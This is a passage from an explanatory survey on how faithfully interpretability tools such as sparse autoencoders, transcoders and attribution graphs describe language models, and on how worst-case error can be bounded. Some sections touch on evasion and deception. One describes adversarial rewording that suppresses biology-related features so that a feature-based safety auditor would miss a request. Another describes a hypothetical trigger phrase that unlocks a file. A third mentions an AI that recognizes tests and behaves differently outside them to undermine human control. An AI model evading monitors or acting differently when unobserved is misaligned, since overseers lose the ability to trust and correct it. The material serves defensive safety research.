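A cruder test checks whether both networks have the same most likely next token. The full replacement for the 18-layer research model passed only half the time, but its test was fairly hard. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes the many tokens that are easy to predict. The replacement also had to substitute for every MLP at once, so each transcoder received activations that earlier transcoders had already distorted and that it was not trained on.

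Tests of one layer at a time miss this accumulation of errors. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, warns that a small error in each block can grow into a substantial change in the picture over 16 layers and four rounds of processing. Its transcoders for the image had normalized errors of 0.04 to 0.30. To judge whether the full replacement works, the paper compares complete images from the two models rather than treating these figures as evidence.

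### Error terms in circuit tracing

Attribution graphs like the one for Dallas describe what Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls a local replacement model, rather than the full replacement model. The local model includes error terms that correct the transcoder on a single prompt.

For example, suppose an MLP outputs (4, 3) on some prompt and the transcoder outputs (4, 1). Adding the error term, (0, 2), makes the match exact. A transcoder that always output (0, 0) would also match exactly, with an error term of (4, 3), even though it explained nothing. The error terms are also fixed, so if someone suppresses the "Dallas" feature in the local model, any information about Dallas in the error terms stays the same, whereas in the original network it might have changed.

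Attribution graphs do show the error terms, as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation depends on them. They ignore the sign of each link and scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. If the matrix A holds these scaled links, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the influence of every node on every other along paths of all lengths. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the input tokens through features, rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score takes each node, finds the share of its input that does not come from error nodes, and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

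Take an invented graph with a single path. The output "Austin" gets 80% of its input from a "Texas" feature, which gets 75% of its own from a "Dallas" feature, which gets 90% from the word "Dallas". Error nodes supply the rest at each step. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.54. The three nodes have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, so the completeness score is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.81.

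The graph is 81% complete, yet 46% of the influence on the answer comes from nodes that nobody can interpret. The two figures differ because completeness gives partial credit for each step, while the replacement score counts only unbroken paths through interpretable nodes.

Real graphs show the same gap. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph made with a 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.95 and 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, both small models. Scores from different papers may also measure different things. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), only features in a labeled group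 count toward the scores, so a graph can score lower because nobody has grouped its features.

Neither score measures whether a feature's label is right, and improving a replacement model's predictions doesn't necessarily improve either score. In a joint report on circuit tracing (opening section by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath), researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the unexplained variance hardly changed, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a linear connection from each transcoder's input to its output lowered the reconstruction error but didn't improve replacement scores on GPT-2, possibly because the connection passed on errors from earlier layers.

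### Agreement under intervention

A more direct test of explanatory faithfulness is to change something inside the network and see whether the description predicts the effect. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The estimates are good enough to suggest which experiments to run, but many individual predictions are wrong.

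The researchers also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the normalized error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over later layers, and the size of the effects became far less accurate than their direction. Larger dictionaries made this worse, even though they had lower reconstruction error. The researchers suspect the sizes were inaccurate because the local model holds fixed a rescaling step that the original recalculates for each activation.

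The result of an intervention also depends on how researchers carry it out. Suppose a description leaves out a part of the network whose output is always 5. To test whether the description is enough on its own, researchers have to remove that part's contribution. If they set the output to zero, everything downstream may stop working. If they use the part's output on another input, nothing changes, because that output is also 5. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that the same circuit can get a very bad score from the first method and a very good one from the second. The second method is fair if the description is only meant to explain why different inputs give different answers, but not if it is meant to list everything the network needs.

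Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this problem into a definition. They work at Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to be interpretable from the start. They call an explanation faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, and only if it meets two conditions. One is agreement:

|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ,

where Δℓ is the measured change in an output's score (its logit, before the network converts scores to probabilities), Δℓ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts in advance, and ξ is the tolerance. If an explanation credits "Texas" with 2.0 points of the score for "Austin", and removing "Texas" lowers the score by 1.7, the explanation is off by 0.3. It passes with a tolerance of 0.5 and fails with a tolerance of 0.2.

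The other condition, validity, requires that training prepared the network for the altered state. Otherwise, the experiment may show only how the network behaves when given meaningless values. A zeroed layer usually fails this condition, which is another reason to distrust loss recovered, because L_zero measures how much the zeros disrupt later layers as well as how much information the layer carried. Using the mean can also fail. If a part of the network outputs either 1 or −1, its mean may be 0, a value it never produces.

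Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet both conditions. Its training constantly hid tokens behind a mask, so masking a word to see whether it mattered creates a familiar situation. Just before the output, the model also passes its computation through a layer of labeled concepts, and the score for each token y is an exact sum,

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the part that no concept accounts for. Removing a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly φ_c(y), so ξ can be zero. The definition also requires the concepts to cover at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developers to report ρ(y) openly.

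The exactness applies only to this last step. The concept layer holds about 4% of the model's weights, and the sum does not explain how the other 96% determine which concepts are present. Madsen and colleagues say they are not claiming to make the whole model understandable. They also note that a concept labeled "sports" could carry hidden information about gender. The predicted effect of removing the concept would then be right, but its label would be incomplete.

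Applied strictly, the validity condition would rule out most experiments on ordinary models. Anthropic did not train Claude 3.5 Haiku with its representation of Texas swapped for one of California, for example. The Sacramento result is still evidence, since a network in a meaningless state is unlikely to name the right capital by accident. Negative results are harder to interpret. If suppressing a feature makes a model output nonsense, the feature may have been essential, or the intervention may have broken the model. For edits to internal concepts, Madsen and colleagues recommend staying within the range of values that the network normally produces, which researchers can also do with ordinary models.

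### What the unexplained part contains

Researchers sometimes call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of this error, so it is not all random noise, which would be fairly safe to ignore. Missing features would make the error predictable in this way. If an SAE had not learned a "rhyme" feature, for example, its reconstructions would tend to fall short along the rhyme direction whenever a text rhymed, and the original activation would reveal when this happened. The predictable part of the error was smaller for SAEs with larger dictionaries, as one would expect if they had learned some of the missing features.

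*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that Gemma-2-9b SAEs trained only on clinical text left less error than general-purpose SAEs, and that a linear function could predict less of the remaining error. An SAE that covers one subject can use its whole dictionary for that subject's details. The remaining error seems to be of a different kind, and adding more features of the usual sort may not remove it.

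If an SAE misses many features, rare concepts are probably overrepresented among them. Training pushes an SAE to lower its average error, and learning a concept that appears once in a million tokens barely lowers it. Some concepts that safety researchers care about may be that rare in ordinary text.

Error nodes also matter more on some prompts than others. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* says that they carry a significant share of the causal influence, especially on complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts. In one case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with misspellings and odd capital letters, and the model refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers could see that features related to refusal were active but not what had activated them. An average score over ordinary text would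 not reveal this gap. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, warn more generally that graphs dominated by error nodes may miss important mechanisms.

### Fewer errors or fewer features

Researchers can usually reduce the error by allowing more features to be active at once, but with enough active features, the description no longer simplifies the activation. An activation in Gemma-2-2B's main stream has 2,304 entries, and a description with one feature for each entry could have no error but would only relabel those entries. The Gemma-2-2B SAEs that recovered at least 98% of the loss used roughly 1,000 to 2,000 active features per token, so they did not simplify the activation very much.

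Error figures are therefore comparable only at a similar number of active features, which researchers can choose. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for models of up to 27 billion weights, comes in three versions. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives their targets as about 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 active features. A lower target gives researchers a shorter list to read but leaves more out.

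Researchers can simplify attribution graphs in two ways: by limiting the number of active transcoder features during training, and by pruning the nodes with the least influence afterward. The joint report on circuit tracing found that relying on either method alone gives worse results. It recommends training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

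Pruning has a measurable cost if the deleted nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues made four versions of the same graph:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Readability also depends on how many steps a reader has to follow. In graphs for a prompt about capital cities, influence travelled an average of 2.3 steps from input to output with a cross-layer transcoder, and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The merged version is much easier to read. But in the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other over several layers.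 If the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves it out.

Ameisen and colleagues prune to the 55-node version by default. They describe their thresholds as arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. People in the apartment-price experiments did worse with eight visible weights than with none. Even 55 nodes may therefore be too many for most readers, although pruning to that size lowers completeness by another 12 points.

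## Bounding the error on the worst input

A low average error doesn't rule out a dangerous failure. The worst-case error is the largest gap between the description and the network on any input in a stated set. An error of 100 on one input in a million adds only 0.0001 to the average error, but it makes the worst-case error at least 100.

In a safety setting, for example, a network might release a file to authorised users, as its description says, but also to anyone whose message contains one odd phrase. Ordinary test messages would almost never contain the phrase.

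### How much random testing can rule out

If a description fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random tests miss every failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For one failure in a million and 100,000 tests, this is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.905,

so the tests find nothing wrong about 90% of the time. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, researchers have to bring this chance down to 5%, which takes about three million tests without a single failure. Ruling out one in a billion takes three billion.

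A network that answers 100 million messages a day and fails on one in a million will fail about 100 times a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) says that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties". This arithmetic also depends on the tests resembling the inputs the network gets in use. Someone who knows an odd phrase that triggers the failure can type it every time, and a change in where the inputs come from can make a rare input common.

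No finite number of tests gives certainty unless researchers also know something about the inside of the network. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that for any finite set of test points between 0 and 1, there are two different ReLU networks, each with only three hidden neurons, that agree on all of them. For example, suppose researchers test a network at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and it outputs 0 every time. They might describe it as "always outputs 0". But the network could be computing

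1,000 × [ReLU(x − 0.42) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.45) + ReLU(x − 0.48)],

which is 0 everywhere except between 0.42 and 0.48, where it rises to 30. The weights would settle the matter. If they showed that the output never changes faster than the input, it could not rise above 0.05 between two test points that are 0.1 apart. Even then, testing a grid of points works only for very small inputs. An activation in GPT-2 has 768 entries, and a grid with 11 values for each entry would have 11⁷⁶⁸ points.

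### Rewording a sentence to change its features

Researchers can find failures faster by searching for them. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff searched for small changes in wording that alter which features an SAE or transcoder reports. They tested publicly available SAEs and transcoders for five small open models.

They took sentences from Wikipedia, each containing a target word with many meanings, and changed the words before the target. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym. A medium change replaced every content word before the target. For a major change, a language model rephrased the sentence but kept the target word.

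Ladner and Althoff then compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after the change. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If 10 of the 20 features stay, the two lists contain 30 different features, and J is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the overlap in each model's worst layer.

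| Model | Tool | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
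| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

For GPT-2's SAE, an overlap of 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features remained after one word was replaced with a synonym, and 0.05 means that about two remained after a full rephrasing. GPT-2's transcoder was much more stable than its SAE, but for Gemma 2 2B the SAE was more stable.

These figures come from activations chosen by an optimisation algorithm, however, not from real paraphrases. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the lowest and highest value that each entry of the activation at the target word took across all the paraphrases. The algorithm then searched within those ranges for the combination of values that changed the top features most. If two paraphrases gave the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the algorithm could choose (1, 1), even if no sentence produces it. With hundreds or thousands of entries, most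 combinations probably match no sentence. The table may therefore overstate how much a person could change the features by rewording a request. It may also understate how unstable the features are within those ranges, because the algorithm can miss the worst combination.

The same caution applies to the paper's main example, a request to describe how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. Four of the eight strongest features on "culture" in Gemma 2 2B had biology-related labels, such as mold growth, and none of those four remained in the top eight after the attack. The paper presents this as the effect of a trivial synonym swap, such as "somebody" for "someone", and warns that a safety auditor who relied on the features would let the request through. According to its appendix, however, the swap only helped to set the ranges within which the algorithm searched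 for a point that suppressed those four features. The example shows that the SAE's features are fragile near this sentence, but not that typing "somebody" would mislead an auditor.

A change in the features doesn't always mean the SAE is wrong. GPT-2 changed its most likely next token on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful description of a network should change when the network's computation does. A stable list doesn't prove that an SAE is faithful either, because an SAE that reported the same 20 harmless features for every input would have a perfect overlap of 1.

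### Proving a limit for every point in a range

Ladner and Althoff therefore also compare each SAE or transcoder directly with the network. They call a transcoder δ-equivalent to an MLP on a set of activations H if

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H,

where the double bars with ∞ stand for the largest difference in any single entry. For an SAE, the condition is ‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ. The set H is a box made of the same ranges as before. Unlike an average error, δ covers every point in the box, including the points nobody tried.

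A single point where the error exceeds a proposed δ proves that δ is too small, but proving that δ is large enough is much harder because the argument must cover every point. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 30 of them can have over a billion on-off patterns, and the largest error may occur in any of them. The general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that adding random noise to the weights doesn't remove the difficulty, even for networks with one hidden layer.

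Practical verifiers compute an upper bound on the error that is guaranteed to hold but may be higher than the true maximum. Suppose a small network computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the description of it is "it outputs its input". For x between −0.1 and 1, the largest error is 0.2, at x = −0.1.

The crudest method works out the range of each part separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) between 0 and 0.1, and x itself between −0.1 and 1, so the error, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − x, must lie between −1 and 1.2. This is true but not very useful, because it combines values that need different x's. A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line and a small remainder:

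ReLU(x) = 0.909x + a remainder between 0 and 0.091

ReLU(−x) = −0.091x + a remainder between 0 and 0.091

Adding these and subtracting x gives an error of −0.182x plus a remainder between 0 and 0.182. This error stays between −0.182 and 0.2 over the whole range of x, so the verifier can prove a δ of 0.2, which is exactly the worst-case error. With thousands of ReLUs, the remainders add up, and the bound the verifier can prove is usually higher than the true worst-case error.

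Ladner and Althoff apply the second method to the difference between an MLP and its transcoder, or between an activation and its SAE reconstruction. They start with a guess for δ, halve it whenever the verifier succeeds and double it whenever it fails, until they have narrowed down the smallest value they can prove. The true worst-case error is at most this value and at least the largest error the attacks have found.

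In GPT-2's first layers, the proved limits were fairly small. At layer 1, the SAE's typical δ was below 1, about as large as the changes that the attacks caused in the network's own activations. The limits were much larger in later layers. The attacks also produced larger errors there, so the increase was not due only to a weakness of the verifier.

The researchers then retrained the SAE for layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the error range the verifier computes. The typical proved limit on the error fell by about 90%. The retrained SAE also used fewer features on unaltered sentences, an average of 13.9 instead of 74.4, so the gain didn't come from making the description longer.

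After retraining, the limit at layer 6 was still high, with a median of about 50 and values above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences. Retraining also made the SAE worse close to ordinary inputs. It nearly tripled the median limit, from 11 to 30, when each entry could move by only 0.01, though it lowered the median from 320 to 95 when each entry could move by 0.1.

The verifier can compute the lowest and highest strength each feature could have anywhere in the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 only if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest value. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original 20 met this condition. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself not being very robust, which is plausible given that 21% of its predictions changed.

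The whole network also has no guarantee yet. The researchers checked each layer separately, using a box built from activations they had recorded at that layer. To join the layers into one proof, every output from one layer's box must fit inside the next layer's box, and at layer 6 the boxes were about five times too small. Even a small δ would not show that the SAE has a feature for every dangerous concept, or that the remaining error can't change the model's answer.

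### Turning an interpretation into a proof

Compact proofs use an interpretation of the network and also test it, unlike Ladner and Althoff's verifier, which needs no interpretation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used interpretations to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. Each proof consists of a calculation of b from the network's weights and an argument that, for any weights, b never exceeds the true accuracy.

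They graded the proofs on tightness, which is b divided by the true accuracy, and on length, measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Running the network on every possible input gives a perfectly tight bound but takes longest. Claiming that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work but is useless. A good interpretation should allow a short proof to give a tight bound, much as a good rule shortens a two-part code.

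Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers from different random starts, each with one attention head and no MLP. Each network read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest, a task called Max-of-K (here K is 4). The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to find the true accuracy by trying them all.

They inspected one network closely and found that it solves the task in two steps. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, then copies each number to the output in proportion to its weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 therefore has a weight of 3.4 against a total of 3 for the 49s, and the network outputs 50. If the factor were below 3, the network would output 49. Measurements on all 151 networks were consistent with this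 account. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

The first proof uses only a little of this understanding. Suppose the input is 12, 30, 50, 7. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of 12 and 30 can't cause a wrong answer if neither number could do so alone. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other.

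Shorter proofs rely on the two-step account. The last number hardly affects how much attention the others receive, and numbers well below the largest receive very little. The proof can therefore treat all the small numbers as one case and assume that the network copies the most harmful of them. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
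|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different values | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Group the small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Group the small numbers, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

The last two rows differ only in how they combine parts of the network. For example, suppose one part adds y to the score of the right answer and another subtracts y, where y is either 0 or 10. The two always cancel. But a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately has to allow for 0 from the first and −10 from the second, for a total of −10. In the better proof, Gross and colleagues move the average effect of one part into the other before they take the worst values. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy without any new facts about the network.

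Anything the interpretation leaves out loosens the bound, because the proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of the network take the most harmful values possible. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It is much stricter than setting those parts to zero or to their mean, and it makes the bound a test of how faithful the interpretation is. Some of the short proofs reduced the attention pattern to the rule that larger numbers receive more attention. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that followed this rule more closely.

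Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take account of many explanatory virtues at once, whereas most methods neglect simplicity. Later work has stayed with small or specialised networks, such as those that learned to combine group elements. Ladner and Althoff mention a 2026 paper by Hadad, Katz and Bassan that finds circuits with provable guarantees, but in vision models.

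A compact proof takes every possible input into account but guarantees only an average. An accuracy of at least 95.31% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof doesn't identify them. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the bound would have to be above 99.9999%. No valid proof could give that bound for a typical network here, because the networks are wrong on about 13,000 inputs on average. The method allows safety researchers to replace accuracy with a score for one dangerous output, but they would need a bound just as tight.

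### How small errors compound

Worst-case limits overstate the error more as a computation gets longer. In the Max-of-K networks, the attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices. If researchers multiply them first and then approximate the result with the single rule, the error is small. Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix before multiplying, which would have shortened the proof. Each approximation was good, but once they allowed for the leftover errors combining in the worst way, the limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

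They call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. The remaining errors look like noise, and nobody has a short explanation of why they don't build up. Multiplying out the matrices shows that they don't, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid that computation.

The effect grows quickly with depth. Suppose a network has 30 layers and its description is off by 1% at each. If every layer pushes the result in the same direction, the errors multiply to

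1.01³⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. If the errors are independent and equally likely to push up or down, they partly cancel, and the typical total is √30 × 1%, or about 5.5%. Both figures assume that no layer amplifies the errors it receives. A proof has to allow for 35% unless somebody can show that the errors cancel.

Tests on ordinary inputs might well show an error close to 5.5%, but that wouldn't justify treating the errors as independent. If the SAEs at several layers all lack the same feature, their errors can line up whenever a text involves that feature. An attacker can also look for inputs on which the errors line up.

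### Estimating rare failures without a proof

Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst-case assumption and looking for heuristic guarantees about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, works on such guarantees and describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. In its heuristic explanations, ARC treats quantities as independent until someone finds a reason they are not.

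Suppose two filters each miss one harmful request in a thousand. If nothing else is known, the natural estimate is that one in a million gets past both. Then someone discovers that neither filter catches harmful requests in Welsh, which make up one in 2,000 of all harmful requests. The estimate has to rise to at least one in 2,000. A proof never needs this kind of correction, but without knowing how the filters' mistakes are related, one could prove only that at most one in a thousand gets past both.

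*Competing with sampling* says that ARC's explanations could be as large and incomprehensible as the networks they explain, because an algorithm would read them and calculate the answer. ARC therefore doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy to make its explanations readable. A safety team would learn how often a network is likely to do something, but might not understand why.

The quantity of most interest is the probability of a rare and harmful output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study low probability estimation, which means estimating probabilities too small for random sampling. They study it partly because a change in the inputs can make rare outputs much more common. They compared two kinds of method on small transformers.

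Importance sampling estimates how often a rare output occurs by making the inputs that produce it more common, then correcting for the increase. Suppose an output occurs exactly when two particular words appear in the same text, and each word appears independently in one text in a thousand. Researchers sampling at random would need about a million texts to see the output once. If they instead put each word independently into half of their texts, about a quarter of the texts produce the output. Texts with both words are now 500 × 500 = 250,000 times more common than before, so the researchers divide 0.25 by 250,000 and get an estimate of one in a million.

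Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output without needing an example of it. Researchers fit a curve to the model's output scores on ordinary inputs and extend it to values they haven't seen. If the scores follow a bell curve, and the rare output occurs only when the score is at least 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, its estimated probability is about one in a million. The estimate depends on the curve still fitting the scores that far from the mean.

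Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and that both did better than random sampling. But importance sampling depends on the search finding inputs like the odd phrase. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* presents a newer method that works towards the rare output in stages. If one input in ten passes a first threshold, and one in ten of those passes a second, then six such stages reach a probability of one in a million. The paper covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It also introduces a way to score estimates that accounts for both underestimates, which can hide a real failure, and overestimates, which can waste an auditor's time.

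### Reading probabilities from the weights

ARC's latest results don't require running the network on any inputs. In a simple case, a neuron adds two independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and applies ReLU. The sum follows a bell curve with variance 2, and a standard formula gives the neuron's average output as √(2 / 2π), or about 0.56.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole MLPs with random weights. For each layer, the algorithm tracks the neurons' average activations and how they vary together. If more accuracy is needed, it can also track finer departures from a bell curve. It then uses the weights to calculate the same statistics for the next layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than 100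 times as efficient as random sampling.

The advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers estimated how often the value reaching a neuron in the last hidden layer would exceed 3, giving their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random samples need. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was still below 30% for events 100 times rarer, or about one in 570,000. It continued to beat every other method they tried until the events were almost as rare as one in 57 million.

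Unlike language models, random networks contain no learned rules, so they don't have the kind of failure safety researchers worry about, such as an odd phrase that unlocks a file. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that in a trained network, specific departures from a bell curve can become much more important, and the algorithm would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the messages people send to a chatbot.

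Current methods still fall short even on very small trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For one with 432 parameters, ARC would regard just matching the accuracy of random sampling as a major breakthrough.

The algorithm also does worse in deeper networks. With two hidden layers, its best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With eight, the most detailed versions started to do worse than sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC says that its methods break down as depth grows, and it offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one contestant reports that an attempt to calculate the answer from the weights did worse than ordinary random sampling. The contestant then switched to an improved form of sampling, which scored 23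 times better. This is only one entry, but it suggests that sampling will be hard to beat in deeper networks.

ARC persists because sampling may fail for the most important questions. It wants to know whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation, but a highly intelligent system may recognize the tests designed to find this out. In that case, three million samples without a failure would not rule one out, because the system might behave differently outside the tests.

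In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director describes its plan as two bets. The director thinks it very likely that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern by training a network. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

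In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to guarantee a limit on error while keeping the description of the network readable. Researchers would choose a quantity that matters for safety and the largest error they can accept in it. They would then try to show that, given the description, disturbing only the details it leaves out cannot change the quantity by more than that amount. This depends on a property physicists call separation of scales, and Greenspan, Berman and colleagues expect it to hold rigorously only in toy models and under restricted conditions at first.

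## Which details a description can leave out

Greenspan and colleagues take their idea of a safe omission from renormalization in physics, where systems often have too many parts to track one by one. The example in Lauren Greenspan's roadmap is a bridge, which an engineer can design safely without considering quantum effects. The atoms affect the bridge only through a few quantities, such as the stiffness of the steel. Renormalization is a family of methods for finding the quantities that matter at a chosen scale. A physicist removes some of the fine detail, a step called coarse-graining, and then adjusts the rules for the remaining parts to compensate.

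### Removing every second spin

The Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, shows how this works. In one dimension, the magnet is a chain of spins, each either +1 or −1. The probability of any arrangement is proportional to

exp(K × Σ σᵢσᵢ₊₁),

where σᵢ is the spin at position i, and the coupling K sets how strongly neighbours tend to agree. When K is 1, neighbours agree 88% of the time. Their correlation, which is the average of their product, is tanh K, or 0.76.

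Take three spins in a row, a, s and b, and remove the middle one. Since s could have been +1 or −1, the weight of each combination of a and b is the sum of both cases, e^(K(a+b)) + e^(−K(a+b)). With K = 1, this comes to 7.5 if a and b agree and 2 if they disagree, so they agree 79% of the time. A direct coupling K′ between a and b can produce the same odds. MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group*, a set of lecture notes, gives its value as

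tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

For K = 1, K′ is about 0.66. The new chain has half as many spins and a weaker coupling, but every correlation between the remaining spins is exactly the same. Repeating the step gives couplings of 0.35 and then 0.11. The coupling keeps shrinking towards zero, so spins far enough apart in the original chain are almost independent.

The new chain gives exact answers only to questions about the spins that remain. Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, point out that quantities that depend on the finer details cannot be calculated from a coarse description. For example, a chain with K = −1, in which neighbours disagree 88% of the time, also has a K′ of 0.66. Someone with only the shorter chain could not tell whether neighbours in the original usually agreed or disagreed.

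In two dimensions, the same step makes the description more complicated. Suppose the spins form a square grid, each coupled to the four next to it, and a physicist removes every second spin in a checkerboard pattern. Each removed spin was coupled to four others, so removing it couples those four to one another. If K was 0.5, the remaining spins have a coupling of 0.33 to their nearest neighbours and 0.17 to their diagonal neighbours, plus a coupling of −0.05 among four spins at once. Further steps add more complicated couplings over longer distances.

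Physicists usually drop some of these couplings by hand, which can change the answer to a large-scale question. When K is above about 0.44, most spins line up and the grid becomes a magnet. If a physicist keeps only the nearest-neighbour coupling, that coupling shrinks at every step whatever its starting value, which wrongly implies that the grid never becomes a magnet. *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) also keeps the diagonal coupling but drops the four-spin one, and puts the threshold at 0.507. The MIT notes call most approximations of this kind "uncontrolled", meaning that physicists don't know how large the error could be.

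A simplified neural network could have the same problem. Removing thousands of features might leave a short list whose features interact in complicated ways, and people might find that harder to read than the original list.

### A recipe for networks

Greenspan and colleagues want a procedure for networks that bounds the error from leaving out features. An analyst would supply at least one quantity to preserve (an observable), the largest acceptable change in it (the error budget), a set of features, and a scale with a cutoff between coarse and fine features. The procedure would return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on how much the omitted features can affect the observable.

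Suppose a network releases a file when a score is above zero, and 1,000 features contribute to the score. Twenty of them can each change it by several points. The other 980 can each change it by at most 0.001, so together they can change it by at most 0.98. If the description's score can be off by no more than 0.5, the analyst can't leave out all 980 yet. But if the analyst can also show that no more than 100 of them are ever active at once, together they can change the score by at most 0.1, and a description with only the other 20 features is accurate enough.

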